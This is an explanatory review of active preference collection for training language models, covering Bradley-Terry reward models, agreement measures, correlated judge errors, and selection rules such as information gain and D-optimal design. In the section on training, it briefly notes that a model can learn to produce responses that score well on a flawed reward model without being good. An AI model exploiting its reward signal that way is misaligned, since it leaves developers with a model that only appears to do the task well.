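# How reliably people and AI judges label unusual model outputs in active preference collection

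## What is active preference collection, and what makes a label reliable?

Active preference collection is a way to gather the judgments that developers use to train language models. Usually, a model writes two responses to the same request, and a labeler, either a person or another AI system, marks the better one. Developers train the model on many thousands of these labels. In active collection, an algorithm chooses which pairs the labeler sees, favoring those whose labels it can't yet predict confidently. Labels are expensive and slow to collect, so developers want to train with fewer of them. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard pipeline that used 200,000, though only part of that gain came from the choice of pairs and part came from updating the model continuously.

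The saving depends on the labels being about as good on the chosen pairs as on ordinary ones. They may not be, because an algorithm that selects responses it has little information about may well select unusual ones, which people and AI judges may be bad at judging. This is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret without separating the several meanings of "reliable" and "unusual".

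### From a label to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the field's statistics, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the output of many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers the second answer. That preference is one label, with no score or reason attached.

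To get from such labels to something a training algorithm can use, developers fit a reward model. This is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r, for a given request and response. The standard link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

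If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

The language model then trains against the reward model. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model has flaws, the language model can learn to produce responses that score well without being good, so training includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. (Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains on the labels directly, but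 it relies on the same formula.) Labeling mistakes matter beyond the pairs on which they occur, because training can exploit patterns they leave in the reward model.

The formula also assumes that a labeler's chance of picking the worse response depends only on the score gap. A one-point gap gives a 27% error rate whether the responses are ordinary or bizarre, and whether the topic is breakfast or organic chemistry. Liu and colleagues describe a common refinement that multiplies the gap by a number β for how dependable each labeler is. With a one-point gap, a labeler with β = 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 only 62%. Many methods keep β constant across topics, but they point out that the same person may be highly reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. The standard version also can't represent a labeler who gets worse as responses get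 stranger. Some newer models let β vary with the type of context.

### One turn of the active loop

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that illustrates the loop clearly. It processes a large set of prompts in batches, with five steps for each batch.

1. Generate. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models each write a response.
2. Estimate uncertainty. The reward model predicts a score for every response and also how unsure that prediction is. It does this with an ensemble, a group of small networks that sit on one shared language model. Their average is the score and their spread is the uncertainty.
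3. Select. A selection rule uses the scores and uncertainties to pick two of the responses.
4. Label. An AI judge rates both responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the one with the higher average wins.
5. Refit. The reward model trains again on all the labels so far, and the next batch begins.

The ensemble in step 2 makes the loop "active". Its small networks disagree more on cases where past labels leave the score uncertain, and a new label on one of those cases should teach the reward model more than another label on a case where the networks already tend to agree.

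Step 4 gets much less attention in this literature than step 3. Active learning researchers traditionally call whoever supplies the label an "oracle", and *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses the word for an AI judge that receives exactly the pairs on which the reward model is unsure. Asghari and colleagues simulated their labelers. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, scored both responses, and the program then drew the label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. In that setup, a pair with an unusual response cannot be harder to label than a plain pair with the same score gap. The tenfold saving was measured with these simulated labelers, so it may not hold for labelers who find some responses harder than others.

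### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

A labeler's accuracy is the share of labels that match the correct answer, or a trusted expert's label when the question has no factual answer. Most preference datasets don't include correct answers, so their makers usually report agreement instead, which is how often two labelers give the same label to the same pair of outputs.

Raw agreement can look impressive for dull reasons. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the case of two people who sort utterances into statements and requests for information, in a domain where 95% are statements. If both assigned labels at random in those proportions they would still agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

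kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In another of their examples, the two people agree on 70 of 100 utterances. One uses the label "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times, so chance alone would give 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54% agreement. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. For preference pairs in which the better response is equally likely to appear on either side, chance agreement is close to 50%.

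Agreement says something about accuracy only with a further assumption. Suppose two labelers are each right with probability p and their mistakes are independent. With two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 72% then implies that p is about 83%. The equation also has a second solution, 17%, because two people who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. Kappa in this case is 0.44.

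Suppose both labelers always pick whichever response looks more familiar. They agree 100% of the time and kappa is 1, but they are right only when the more familiar response is also the better one. If that is true of 60% of pairs in an ordinary batch, they are 60% accurate. If a selection rule then finds a batch in which the less familiar response is better in 70% of pairs, their accuracy drops to 30%, while their agreement stays at 100%.

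Real labelers presumably fall somewhere between these cases. If ρ is the correlation between the two labelers' mistakes, with both equally accurate, the formula becomes

agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

Agreement of 72% implies 83% accuracy at ρ = 0, about 77% at ρ = 0.2, and only 63% at ρ = 0.4. A modest amount of shared error can therefore make a respectable agreement figure weak evidence of accuracy. Artstein and Poesio illustrate the general point with witnesses, who may share a prejudice and be wrong together. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, adds that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity or different readings of the task rather than poor data.

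### Random error and shared bias

The two cases above differ in whether the mistakes are random or shared. Random errors vary from labeler to labeler, so a majority vote removes most of them. If three independent labelers are each right 83% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time, and with five it is right about 96% of the time. Shared bias leads most labelers to make the same mistake, so adding more of them makes the wrong answer look more certain. AI judges are subject to both kinds of error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists chance variation in a model's sampled output as random error and consistent misclassification of certain topics as systematic error. Running one judge ten times on the same pair averages out the sampling noise but doesn't correct the systematic misclassification.

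A panel of different AI judges does better than that, but by less than its size suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges (five open-weight models, each with two kinds of prompt) on 1,133 response pairs with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), or about 3.5 here. This number measures how much evidence the panel provides about an average error rate. It does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Three frontier models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors were more correlated, at 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

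A judge that holds a false belief will accept a response that repeats it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each judge tested overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones.

For training, whether labeling mistakes are random or systematic matters more than how many there are. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels. When the simulated labelers made random mistakes, the network scored better against the true labels, because the mistakes contained no pattern to learn. When the labelers overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it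 too, and at lower values of kappa it scored higher against the corrupted labels than against the true ones. Where the true label was only weakly predictable from the input, this happened even at kappa above 0.8, a level many researchers in the field treated as a guarantee of good data. The network sorted items into categories rather than comparing responses, but a reward model also learns patterns in labels, so the result probably carries over.

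### Four things "unusual" can mean

At least four properties could make a pair chosen by a selection rule look hard to label. Each invented pair below isolates one of them.

Someone asks what 15% of 80 is. One response reads "15% of 80 is 14." The other reads "A tenth of eighty is eight, half as much again is four, and together they make twelve, so saith the abacus." The second response is correct and most adults can check it, but its odd wording makes it unfamiliar text. A labeler who picks the first response has probably counted that wording against the right answer. Researchers often measure familiarity as typicality, the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that a pretrained language model gives the text.

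If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the responses "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" are both ordinary and almost equally good. Labels on this near tie will be close to random, which does little harm because either response would do. But near ties make labelers hard to check. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows that when most comparisons are close calls, careful and careless annotators produce statistically similar data, so telling them apart takes many audited samples. Some active methods, including the one in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), still deliberately look for near ties, on the grounds that the most ambiguous pairs are the most informative.

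Someone who takes lithium asks whether ibuprofen is safe. One response calls it the best painkiller to combine with lithium, and the other warns that it can raise lithium to harmful levels. Both are fluent and ordinary in style, but the first is far worse because its advice could poison the reader. A labeler without medical knowledge can only guess or go by tone. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) separates "discriminating" items, on which skilled annotators make far fewer errors than unskilled ones, from "ambiguous" items, on which both err equally. The lithium pair is discriminating, and the Canberra pair, if it has a right answer at all, is ambiguous.

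If someone asks for a birthday message for their brother, and one response jokes about his hairline while the other is sincere, labelers will split, and none of them will be mistaken. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) formalizes this kind of disagreement by treating each labeler's preference between the two responses as fixed and estimating the share of the population that prefers each one. Extra labels then measure the split more precisely, but they don't produce a consensus. If 60% of people prefer the joke, a hundred labels from different people will estimate that share with a standard error of about five percentage points.

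A single agreement figure combines all four, but a few simple checks can separate them. When the same person labels a pair twice, the label often changes if the pair is a near tie but usually stays the same if the choice is a matter of taste. Having experts relabel the pair should reduce mistakes caused by a lack of competence. Rewriting the unusual response in plain words, without changing its content, shows whether the label depended on the wording. Real responses often combine several properties. For example, an original proof in homemade notation is both unfamiliar and too hard for most labelers to judge.

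### New to the reward model, new to the labeler

A selection rule picks responses using the reward model's uncertainty, which doesn't quite match any of the four properties. A response can differ from the reward model's training data and still be familiar to the labeler.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a remark about getting water from lettuce and cucumbers is negative or positive in sentiment. From sixteen generated responses, their rule selects the pair on which the ensemble's predictions vary most, which is "positive" against "Neutral." The pair with the least variation is "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." The reward model had not yet learned from any labels, so its uncertainty reflected its own lack of data. The word "neutral" is not unusual to annotators, and most would label the pair in seconds. The rule worked as intended, because the two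 responses differ in meaning and a label for them is useful.

A reward model can also have low uncertainty about an output that is unfamiliar to the annotator. For example, after training on 50,000 labeled pairs of contract clauses, it may have low uncertainty about the next clause, even if a newly hired annotator has never read a contract. This can happen because labels from any annotator reduce the model's uncertainty, while each annotator's familiarity depends on what they have read.

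How far the two kinds of novelty overlap probably depends on the labeler. A reward model and an AI judge usually both start from language models trained on large, similar collections of text, so they may have the same gaps. A human annotator's gaps may differ from both. A researcher can measure the overlap by computing the ensemble's spread and the text's typicality for each response and checking how closely the two correlate. A high spread alone shows that the reward model needs a label for that response, but not whether the labeler will find the response strange.

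## Which responses do selection rules send to labelers?

Selection rules send very different pairs to labelers. Some select two responses that seem equally good, some select responses unlike the reward model's training data, and one well-known rule selects pairs on which the model is already confident. The kinds of labeling mistakes likely to occur therefore depend partly on the rule.

### Entropy of the policy's outputs

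One simple signal comes from the language model in training, which researchers call the policy. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, rank prompts by how unpredictable the policy's own responses are. Their program samples N responses to a prompt x and averages their negative log-probabilities:

entropy(x) ≈ −(1/N) × [log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(y_N | x)]

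A question about the capital of Australia scores low because the model assigns nearly all the probability to a few ways of saying "Canberra", while a request for a birthday message scores high.

This number is similar to typicality with the sign reversed, since it grows as the responses become less probable. But it uses the current policy instead of the original pretrained model, and it sums over tokens instead of averaging. If every token has a probability of one half, a 20-token response contributes 20 bits and a 200-token response contributes 200, although their typicality is the same. The rule therefore favors open-ended prompts with long answers, where labelers often differ in taste. These answers can look ordinary, since the exact wording of even an ordinary birthday message is improbable. Because the rule chooses only prompts, the two responses may or may not be nearly tied.

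### Predicted ties, and the opposite

A second family of selection rules computes the reward model's predicted probability that response A beats response B and sends labelers the pairs closest to 50%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) has a version for direct preference optimization. When the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, the algorithm trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a label, and it sends only the other pairs to labelers. This reduces the number of labels needed, but labelers don't see the pairs on which the model is confidently wrong.

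A prediction of 50% is also ambiguous. The two responses may be equally good, or the reward model may not have learned enough to tell them apart. Early in training, many predicted ties probably occur because the model has not learned enough, and a labeler may find those pairs easy to judge.

Muldrew and colleagues add a rule that does the reverse, selecting the pairs with the largest predicted score gap from the high-entropy prompts. They reason that a label contradicting a confident prediction produces a large correction. In direct preference optimization, each example's weight in the update is the sigmoid of the loser's predicted score minus the winner's. With a predicted gap of three points, a contradicting label gets a weight of 0.95 and a confirming label 0.05, while a label on a predicted tie gets 0.5 either way. The rule therefore gives a higher average weight than selecting near ties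 only when the model's confident predictions are wrong more than half the time. Their approach still raised the win rate of models with about a billion parameters by 1–6% on average.

Pairs with large predicted gaps should be easy to label if the predictions are roughly right. But a reader can't tell from the name "preference certainty" whether an experiment used such pairs. *CoAct* (2026) includes a baseline with that name, credits it to Muldrew and colleagues, and describes it as selecting the pairs with the *lowest* certainty, which are predicted ties.

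Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 as the labeler in their experiments. They chose it after having GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each label 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its answer more than 90% of the time, and GPT-3.5 only about 60%. Those pairs came from an existing dataset, so the test doesn't show how consistent GPT-4 was on the pairs the rule later selected.

### A robot that asks about 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second

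*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a robotics paper, shows how a selection rule can produce questions that people can't answer. In its example, a household robot needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. The robot starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 m/s as equally likely, and it can show the owner two movements and ask which is better. It asks whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s because a perfect answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference between the two movements.

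The rule behind this question, volume removal, was a popular method at the time. The robot keeps many hypotheses about what the user values, each with a probability. After an answer, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance that such a user would have given that answer. The total then falls below one, and the missing part is the removed volume. If p is the chance of the first answer, averaged over all hypotheses, then

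expected volume removed = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. If the two options are identical, every possible user is indifferent and p is exactly 1/2, so no question scores higher under this rule. But the answer halves the probability of every hypothesis, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues note that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on a different one first.

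They propose choosing questions by information gain instead, which they write as a difference between two uncertainties:

gain = H(answer) − average over possible users of H(answer, given that user)

H is entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the human will say, and the second is the human's own uncertainty about what to choose.

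- Q_A: every possible user is indifferent. The robot can't predict the answer (1 bit), but neither could the user (1 bit), so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.
- Q_B: half of the possible users would certainly choose the first option, and the other half would certainly choose the second. The robot again can't predict the answer (1 bit), but each user is sure of it (0 bits), so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most that a question with two options can yield.

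Volume removal gives both questions the same top score.

The plate example works the same way. Suppose a user's satisfaction falls by one point for every m/s away from their favorite speed, and users answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Nearly every user asked to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s picks the speed closer to their favorite only 55% of the time, so the information gain is about 0.007 bits. Most users have a clear preference between 2 and 8 m/s, and that question gains about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. Volume removal again can't distinguish the two questions.

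Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain and volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm. They simulated 100 users with random preferences and used each rule to choose questions from 500,000 candidates. Learning the users' preferences was faster with information gain on all four tasks, whether or not users could answer "about equal". The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on. But they gave only slightly fewer than with random questions, so most of the benefit to the labeler came from avoiding volume removal's bad questions.

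In the user study, 15 people took part in the car and tossing simulations and 12 in the task with a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, and rated on a seven-point scale how easy each choice was. On all three tasks, people found the information-gain questions easier (p < 0.005). Volume removal more often showed them options they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and for tossing (p < 0.005). On those two tasks, participants also preferred the behavior the robot had learned through information gain (p < 0.05).

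These ratings measure how easy a question felt, which is weaker evidence than accuracy. The participants had also ranked the relevant features in plain language beforehand, to keep their answers consistent, and this may have made every question easier. The later journal article, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), repeats these results but drops the 2019 paper's claim that choosing the best question one at a time comes provably close to the best possible sequence. The article says that information gain has no such guarantee.

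### The human's uncertainty is an assumption

The second term of the gain formula penalizes questions that the robot predicts the human will find hard. The robot calculates the human's uncertainty from a choice model and never observes it directly. In these experiments the choice model is the Bradley-Terry formula, sometimes with an added threshold for the smallest difference a person can perceive. The formula depends only on the score gap between the two options, so a question counts as easy whenever one option is much better than the other for each possible user, however strange the wording.

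Suppose the model predicts that labelers will judge a contested pair correctly 98% of the time, whichever response is better. The calculated information gain is 0.86 bits, so the pair ranks near the top. If one response's odd wording actually lowers their accuracy to 60%, the label provides only 0.03 bits, but the pair's rank stays the same.

A shared bias against odd wording is even harder to detect, because consistent answers look like certainty to the robot.

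Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the choice model limits their method. They also show how to estimate a user's smallest perceivable difference from the data, and how to subtract a penalty from each question's gain. They tried a penalty that favors pairs differing mainly in one feature, which should be easier to interpret. A developer could in principle penalize low typicality in the same way.

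### Disagreement, diversity and Thompson sampling

For language models, the competing hypotheses are usually the members of an ensemble. The table shows three invented pairs of responses, scored by an ensemble of two networks. A positive gap means the network scores response A higher.

| Pair | Score gaps from the two networks | Average chance that A wins | Spread of the gaps | Information gain |
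|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tie | 0 and 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Contested pair | −3 and +3 | 50% | 3 | 0.72 bits |
| Extreme scores | +4 and +10 | 99% | 3 | 0.01 bits |

A rule that looks for predicted ties can't separate the first two pairs. A rule that measures the spread of the score gaps can't separate the last two, although both networks predict that A wins the third. Outliers can get extreme scores, so this rule may send labelers strange responses whose ranking is already clear. Information gain singles out the contested pair, which is usefully new to the reward model because past labels haven't settled which response is better.

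That advantage was slow to appear in practice. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gleave and Irving were the first to select language-model preference data by information gain and found no benefit over random selection. Melo and colleagues attribute this to poor uncertainty estimates and the need to select pairs in batches. A reward model that is uncertain about one pair is usually uncertain about dozens of similar ones, so the rule fills the batch with near-duplicates.

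They address this by adding a diversity score. The program represents each prompt as a point in the language model's feature space, where prompts with similar meanings lie close together. A prompt scores higher if it is far from its neighbors in the pool and if few of those neighbors are already in the training set. The program updates the scores after every pick within a batch, so picking one prompt lowers the scores of others on the same topic. With this addition, the method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on a dataset of Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on one of news summaries. People had labeled both datasets, so unlike a simulation, the test included any mistakes they made on the selected pairs.

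The diversity score directly favors outliers by giving isolated prompts a bonus, even before labeling starts. These prompts may be about rare subjects that few annotators know, or they may be garbled. But the score does not depend on the responses, so a bizarre answer to a common question gets no bonus.

Thompson sampling is instead designed to find good responses. It picks a network at random from the ensemble and takes the response that network scores highest. To get a pair, it does this twice, usually redrawing if both picks are the same. Melo and colleagues cite Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) for applying this "double" version to language models. Early on, the networks score almost every response differently, so the pairs are mostly new to the reward model. Later, the pairs tend to be near ties between the best responses, and poor responses rarely appear.

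The exception is that one network's mistakenly high score can be enough to select an unusual response. Suppose nine of ten networks give the top score to the same sensible answer and the tenth gives it to an oddly worded one. If the algorithm keeps redrawing networks until it has two different responses, it will always send this pair to the labeler. The label is then valuable if the labeler can judge the odd answer, because it can correct the tenth network's mistake.

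### From D-optimal design to deliberate near ties

D-optimal design, which comes from classical statistics, selects the set of pairs that should pin down the reward model's parameters most tightly. In their survey, Liu and colleagues give the information from one pair as

p(1 − p) × Δφ Δφᵀ

where p is the predicted chance that A wins and Δφ is the difference between the lists of numbers that represent the two responses inside the model. The rule adds up these matrices and maximizes the determinant of the total, which rewards differences in directions that earlier pairs have covered poorly.

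A pair gives more information when its outcome is uncertain and when its two responses are far apart in the model's representation. The uncertainty factor, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for a predicted tie and about 0.05 when p is 95%. But information grows with the square of the distance, so a pair three times as far apart in the same direction gives more information than the tie, even when its outcome is 95% certain. Of all these rules, D-optimal design probably most strongly favors responses that are outliers in the model's representation.

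Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (later retitled *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*), argue that such designs spend labels on the wrong pairs. Suppose the reward model estimates one score gap as 3, give or take 2, and another as 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is positive, so the winner is already clear. In the second, the winner could still be either response. Zhao and Jun want the reward model to get the winner right on every pair, so they would label the second. Their objective is to choose how often to sample each pair so as to minimize the worst case of

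uncertainty about the pair's score gap / size of its true score gap

The true gaps are unknown, so their practical version picks the pair with the largest value of

width of the confidence interval − size of the estimated gap

where the width is the "give or take" figure. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A pair estimated at 0, give or take 0.1, scores only 0.1, although a pure near-tie rule would choose it first.

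Responses can tie for two reasons, which may explain the apparent conflict with Bıyık and colleagues, who consider the tie in Q_A worthless. The responses may be practically the same, in which case Δφ is close to zero and a label provides almost no information. Or their merits may balance, for instance when one is more accurate and the other is easier to read. Labels on such a pair help to show how much accuracy people will give up for readability. Each label is still close to a coin flip, though, and the number needed to identify the preferred response grows as 1/gap². With 100 unrelated comparisons, one with a gap of 0.1 and the rest with a gap of 1, Zhao and Jun's formulas imply roughly 200 labels for their method and 10,000 for a rule that looks only at interval width, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

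Selecting only near-ties can fail badly. Zhao and Jun created 100 synthetic pairs, 60 with large gaps and 40 with tiny ones. A rule that selected only near-ties used its labels on the 40 close pairs, which all differed in the same way, so it yielded little information about the other differences. After 10,048 labels, and again after 20,000, it had confidently identified the winner in far fewer pairs than any other method. A version of Zhao and Jun's own algorithm did best.

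Zhao and Jun tested their practical rule on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people compared assistant responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They represented the text with a frozen copy of the language model Gemma 2, and each method chose 50 pairs at a time to train a simple linear reward model. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on pairs chosen by their rule predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those trained using any of the five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while the pure near-tie rule started slowly and almost caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged the picks, and both favored those made using Zhao and Jun's rule, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

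The HH experiment used real human labels, so labeling mistakes on near ties evidently did not cancel the benefit of selecting those pairs. But the held-out test labels came from the same collection effort. If its annotators shared a bias against unfamiliar responses, a reward model that learned this bias would have scored higher on the test.

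## Do people agree less on the items that selection picks?

Hachey, Alex and Becker (2005) tested this directly in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* and found that people agreed modestly less on the items a selection rule ranked highest. Their annotators marked phrases in astronomy papers, which is quite unlike comparing chatbot responses. For response pairs, the evidence is indirect and suggests that whether people agree less depends on the selection rule and on what they disagree about.

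### Two astrophysics students and 1,000 sentences

Hachey and colleagues wanted a program that could find four kinds of phrase in radio astronomy abstracts: names of instruments, names of celestial objects, types of object, and features of a spectrum. Two astrophysics PhD students labeled the same 1,000 sentences, a random sample from a larger pool. The researchers then ranked the sentences with their selection rules, so they could compare agreement on the sentences a rule would have picked first with agreement on the whole set. Because the ranking came after the labeling, the same two people labeled the high-ranked sentences and the rest under the same conditions.

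The rules look for disagreement between two models that learn from the same text but use different features of it. For each token, each model gives a probability to every possible label. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities, p and q, are:

D(p‖q) = sum over labels of p × log(p / q)

The disagreement score is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. One rule averages this score over the sentence, another takes its highest value, and a third compares the phrases that the two models would mark.

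To measure how well the students agreed, Hachey and colleagues used the F-score:

F = 2 × phrases both students marked identically / (student 1's phrases + student 2's phrases)

If one student marks ten phrases and the other twelve, and nine are identical, F is 18/22, or 82%. Across all 1,000 sentences, F was 85.5%. The students gave the same label to 97% of tokens, but most tokens lie outside any phrase and are easy to label.

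Agreement was lower among the top-ranked sentences under all three rules. The paper shows the drop only in a plot, with every value between 76% and 86%, but a table of matches and mismatches gives a rough idea of its size. Among the 100 sentences with the highest average divergence, 16.0% of the entries are mismatches, compared with 13.5% for the full set. When the students disagreed, it was nearly always about where a phrase starts or ends, or whether there is a phrase at all, and rarely about its type.

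Some of that increase comes from the rule favoring a kind of sentence that is harder to label. The students disagreed most about spectral features, which made up 35% of one student's labels in the top 100 sentences and 28% in the full set. If each type of phrase had kept its usual mismatch rate, the change in mix alone would have produced a little under half of the increase. The rest may come from harder examples within each type, or from chance, since 100 sentences is a small sample.

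Across individual sentences, the selection score was only weakly related to agreement. The correlation was −0.09 for the average divergence and about −0.14 for the other two rules. With 1,000 sentences, even a correlation of −0.09 would rarely arise by chance, but one of −0.14 means that the score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in agreement. Part of the correlation comes from sentences in which neither student marked anything, since the students trivially agree on those. Without them, the correlations shrink to between −0.04 and −0.10.

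High-scoring sentences also tended to take longer to label, even per token. The correlation between score and time per token was 0.16 for the average divergence and 0.08 for the rule that compares phrases, but roughly zero for the maximum divergence. Hachey and colleagues warn that sentence length and the number of phrases per sentence partly confound these results. A long sentence full of telescope names gives both the models and the students more chances to differ, even if no single name is hard.

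In a live run, selection still reduced the amount of labeled text needed by 38.5%. The students labeled batches of 50 sentences that the average-divergence rule had picked, and the program reached an F-score of 76 on the test set after about 24,000 tokens, compared with about 39,000 with random selection. The time saved was smaller if the selected text was slower to label, but each token would have had to take about 60% longer to eliminate the saving.

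Agreement may have fallen more in live use than the test suggests. The live rule chose each batch from a pool of roughly 7,800 sentences, so its top 50 were probably more extreme than the test's top 100, which came from a random 1,000. In the test, the students also labeled random sentences rather than one difficult batch after another.

### Hard for the model, or contested among people

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tried eight active selection methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did little or no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. The researchers found a cause other than the labels.

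To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and tracked how confident it was in each correct answer. For 25–30% of the items, its confidence stayed low throughout training. The selection methods picked these items first and moved on to easier ones only as the hard ones ran out. When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly these hard items, active selection became two to three times as efficient as random selection.

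The labels came from existing datasets in which, according to Karamcheti and colleagues, errors were sparse, but the models still couldn't learn the items. Some questions required reading a word on a car, which most people can do, or knowing what an emblem stands for, and these models could do neither. Others were vague, such as a question about what is on a shelf that holds several objects, which people will answer differently. Selecting by the same score therefore yields some items that are hard only for the model and others on which people would disagree. Karamcheti and colleagues didn't measure agreement between annotators, so the experiments don't show how many there are of each.

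Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, studied cases where annotators often disagree. They used datasets of online comments that several annotators had already rated on five-point scales. Each time a selection rule picked a comment, the program returned one of that comment's existing ratings at random. They aimed to train a model to predict the full distribution of a comment's ratings, not just the most common one.

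A standard rule selects the comments on which the model's prediction is most uncertain. It worked well for ratings of whether a comment supports genocide, on which two annotators disagree 37% of the time. It did clearly worse than random selection for ratings of whether a comment dehumanizes people, on which two annotators disagree 69% of the time.

If annotators split evenly on a comment, the best possible prediction is an even split, which is also the most uncertain prediction a model can make. A rule that selects the items the model is most uncertain about therefore keeps selecting such comments even after the model has learned all it can about them, and it should select more contested items as the model gets better at predicting people's opinions. Disagreement doesn't fully explain how well the rule performs, though, because one version of it beat random selection on toxicity ratings,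 where two annotators disagree 52% of the time.

Baumler and colleagues train a second model to predict how much annotators will disagree about a comment, using a small sample of comments with several labels each. Their rule picks the comments on which the main model's uncertainty differs most from the predicted human disagreement. On the dehumanization task, it needed about 566 labels to reach a result that the best alternative reached with 1,022. Unlike information gain, this rule estimates human uncertainty from real disagreements instead of an assumed choice model.

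### Do selection rules find contested response pairs?

We found no study that repeats the astronomy test on language-model outputs, with at least two people labeling both actively selected and randomly selected response pairs. Without one, nobody can say with confidence how much agreement falls when a selection rule chooses the pairs.

The closest substitute is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which analyzes individual annotators' labels from two datasets of response pairs. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. In the paper, a pair is "diverging" if annotators favored different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly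 preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

They then asked whether a reward model's scores could identify the pairs with strong disagreement. If a small gap between the two predicted scores signaled disagreement, a randomly chosen contested pair would usually have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing would give 50%. For Bradley-Terry reward models trained on majority labels, the contested pair had the smaller gap 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual label gave 44% and 49%.

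On these datasets, a rule that sent labelers the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps would probably have picked pairs with strong disagreement no more often than random selection, but it would have picked more ties. On MultiPref, the reward model gave the response it scored higher an average 66% chance of winning when most annotators had called the pair a tie, and 79% when they had agreed on a winner.

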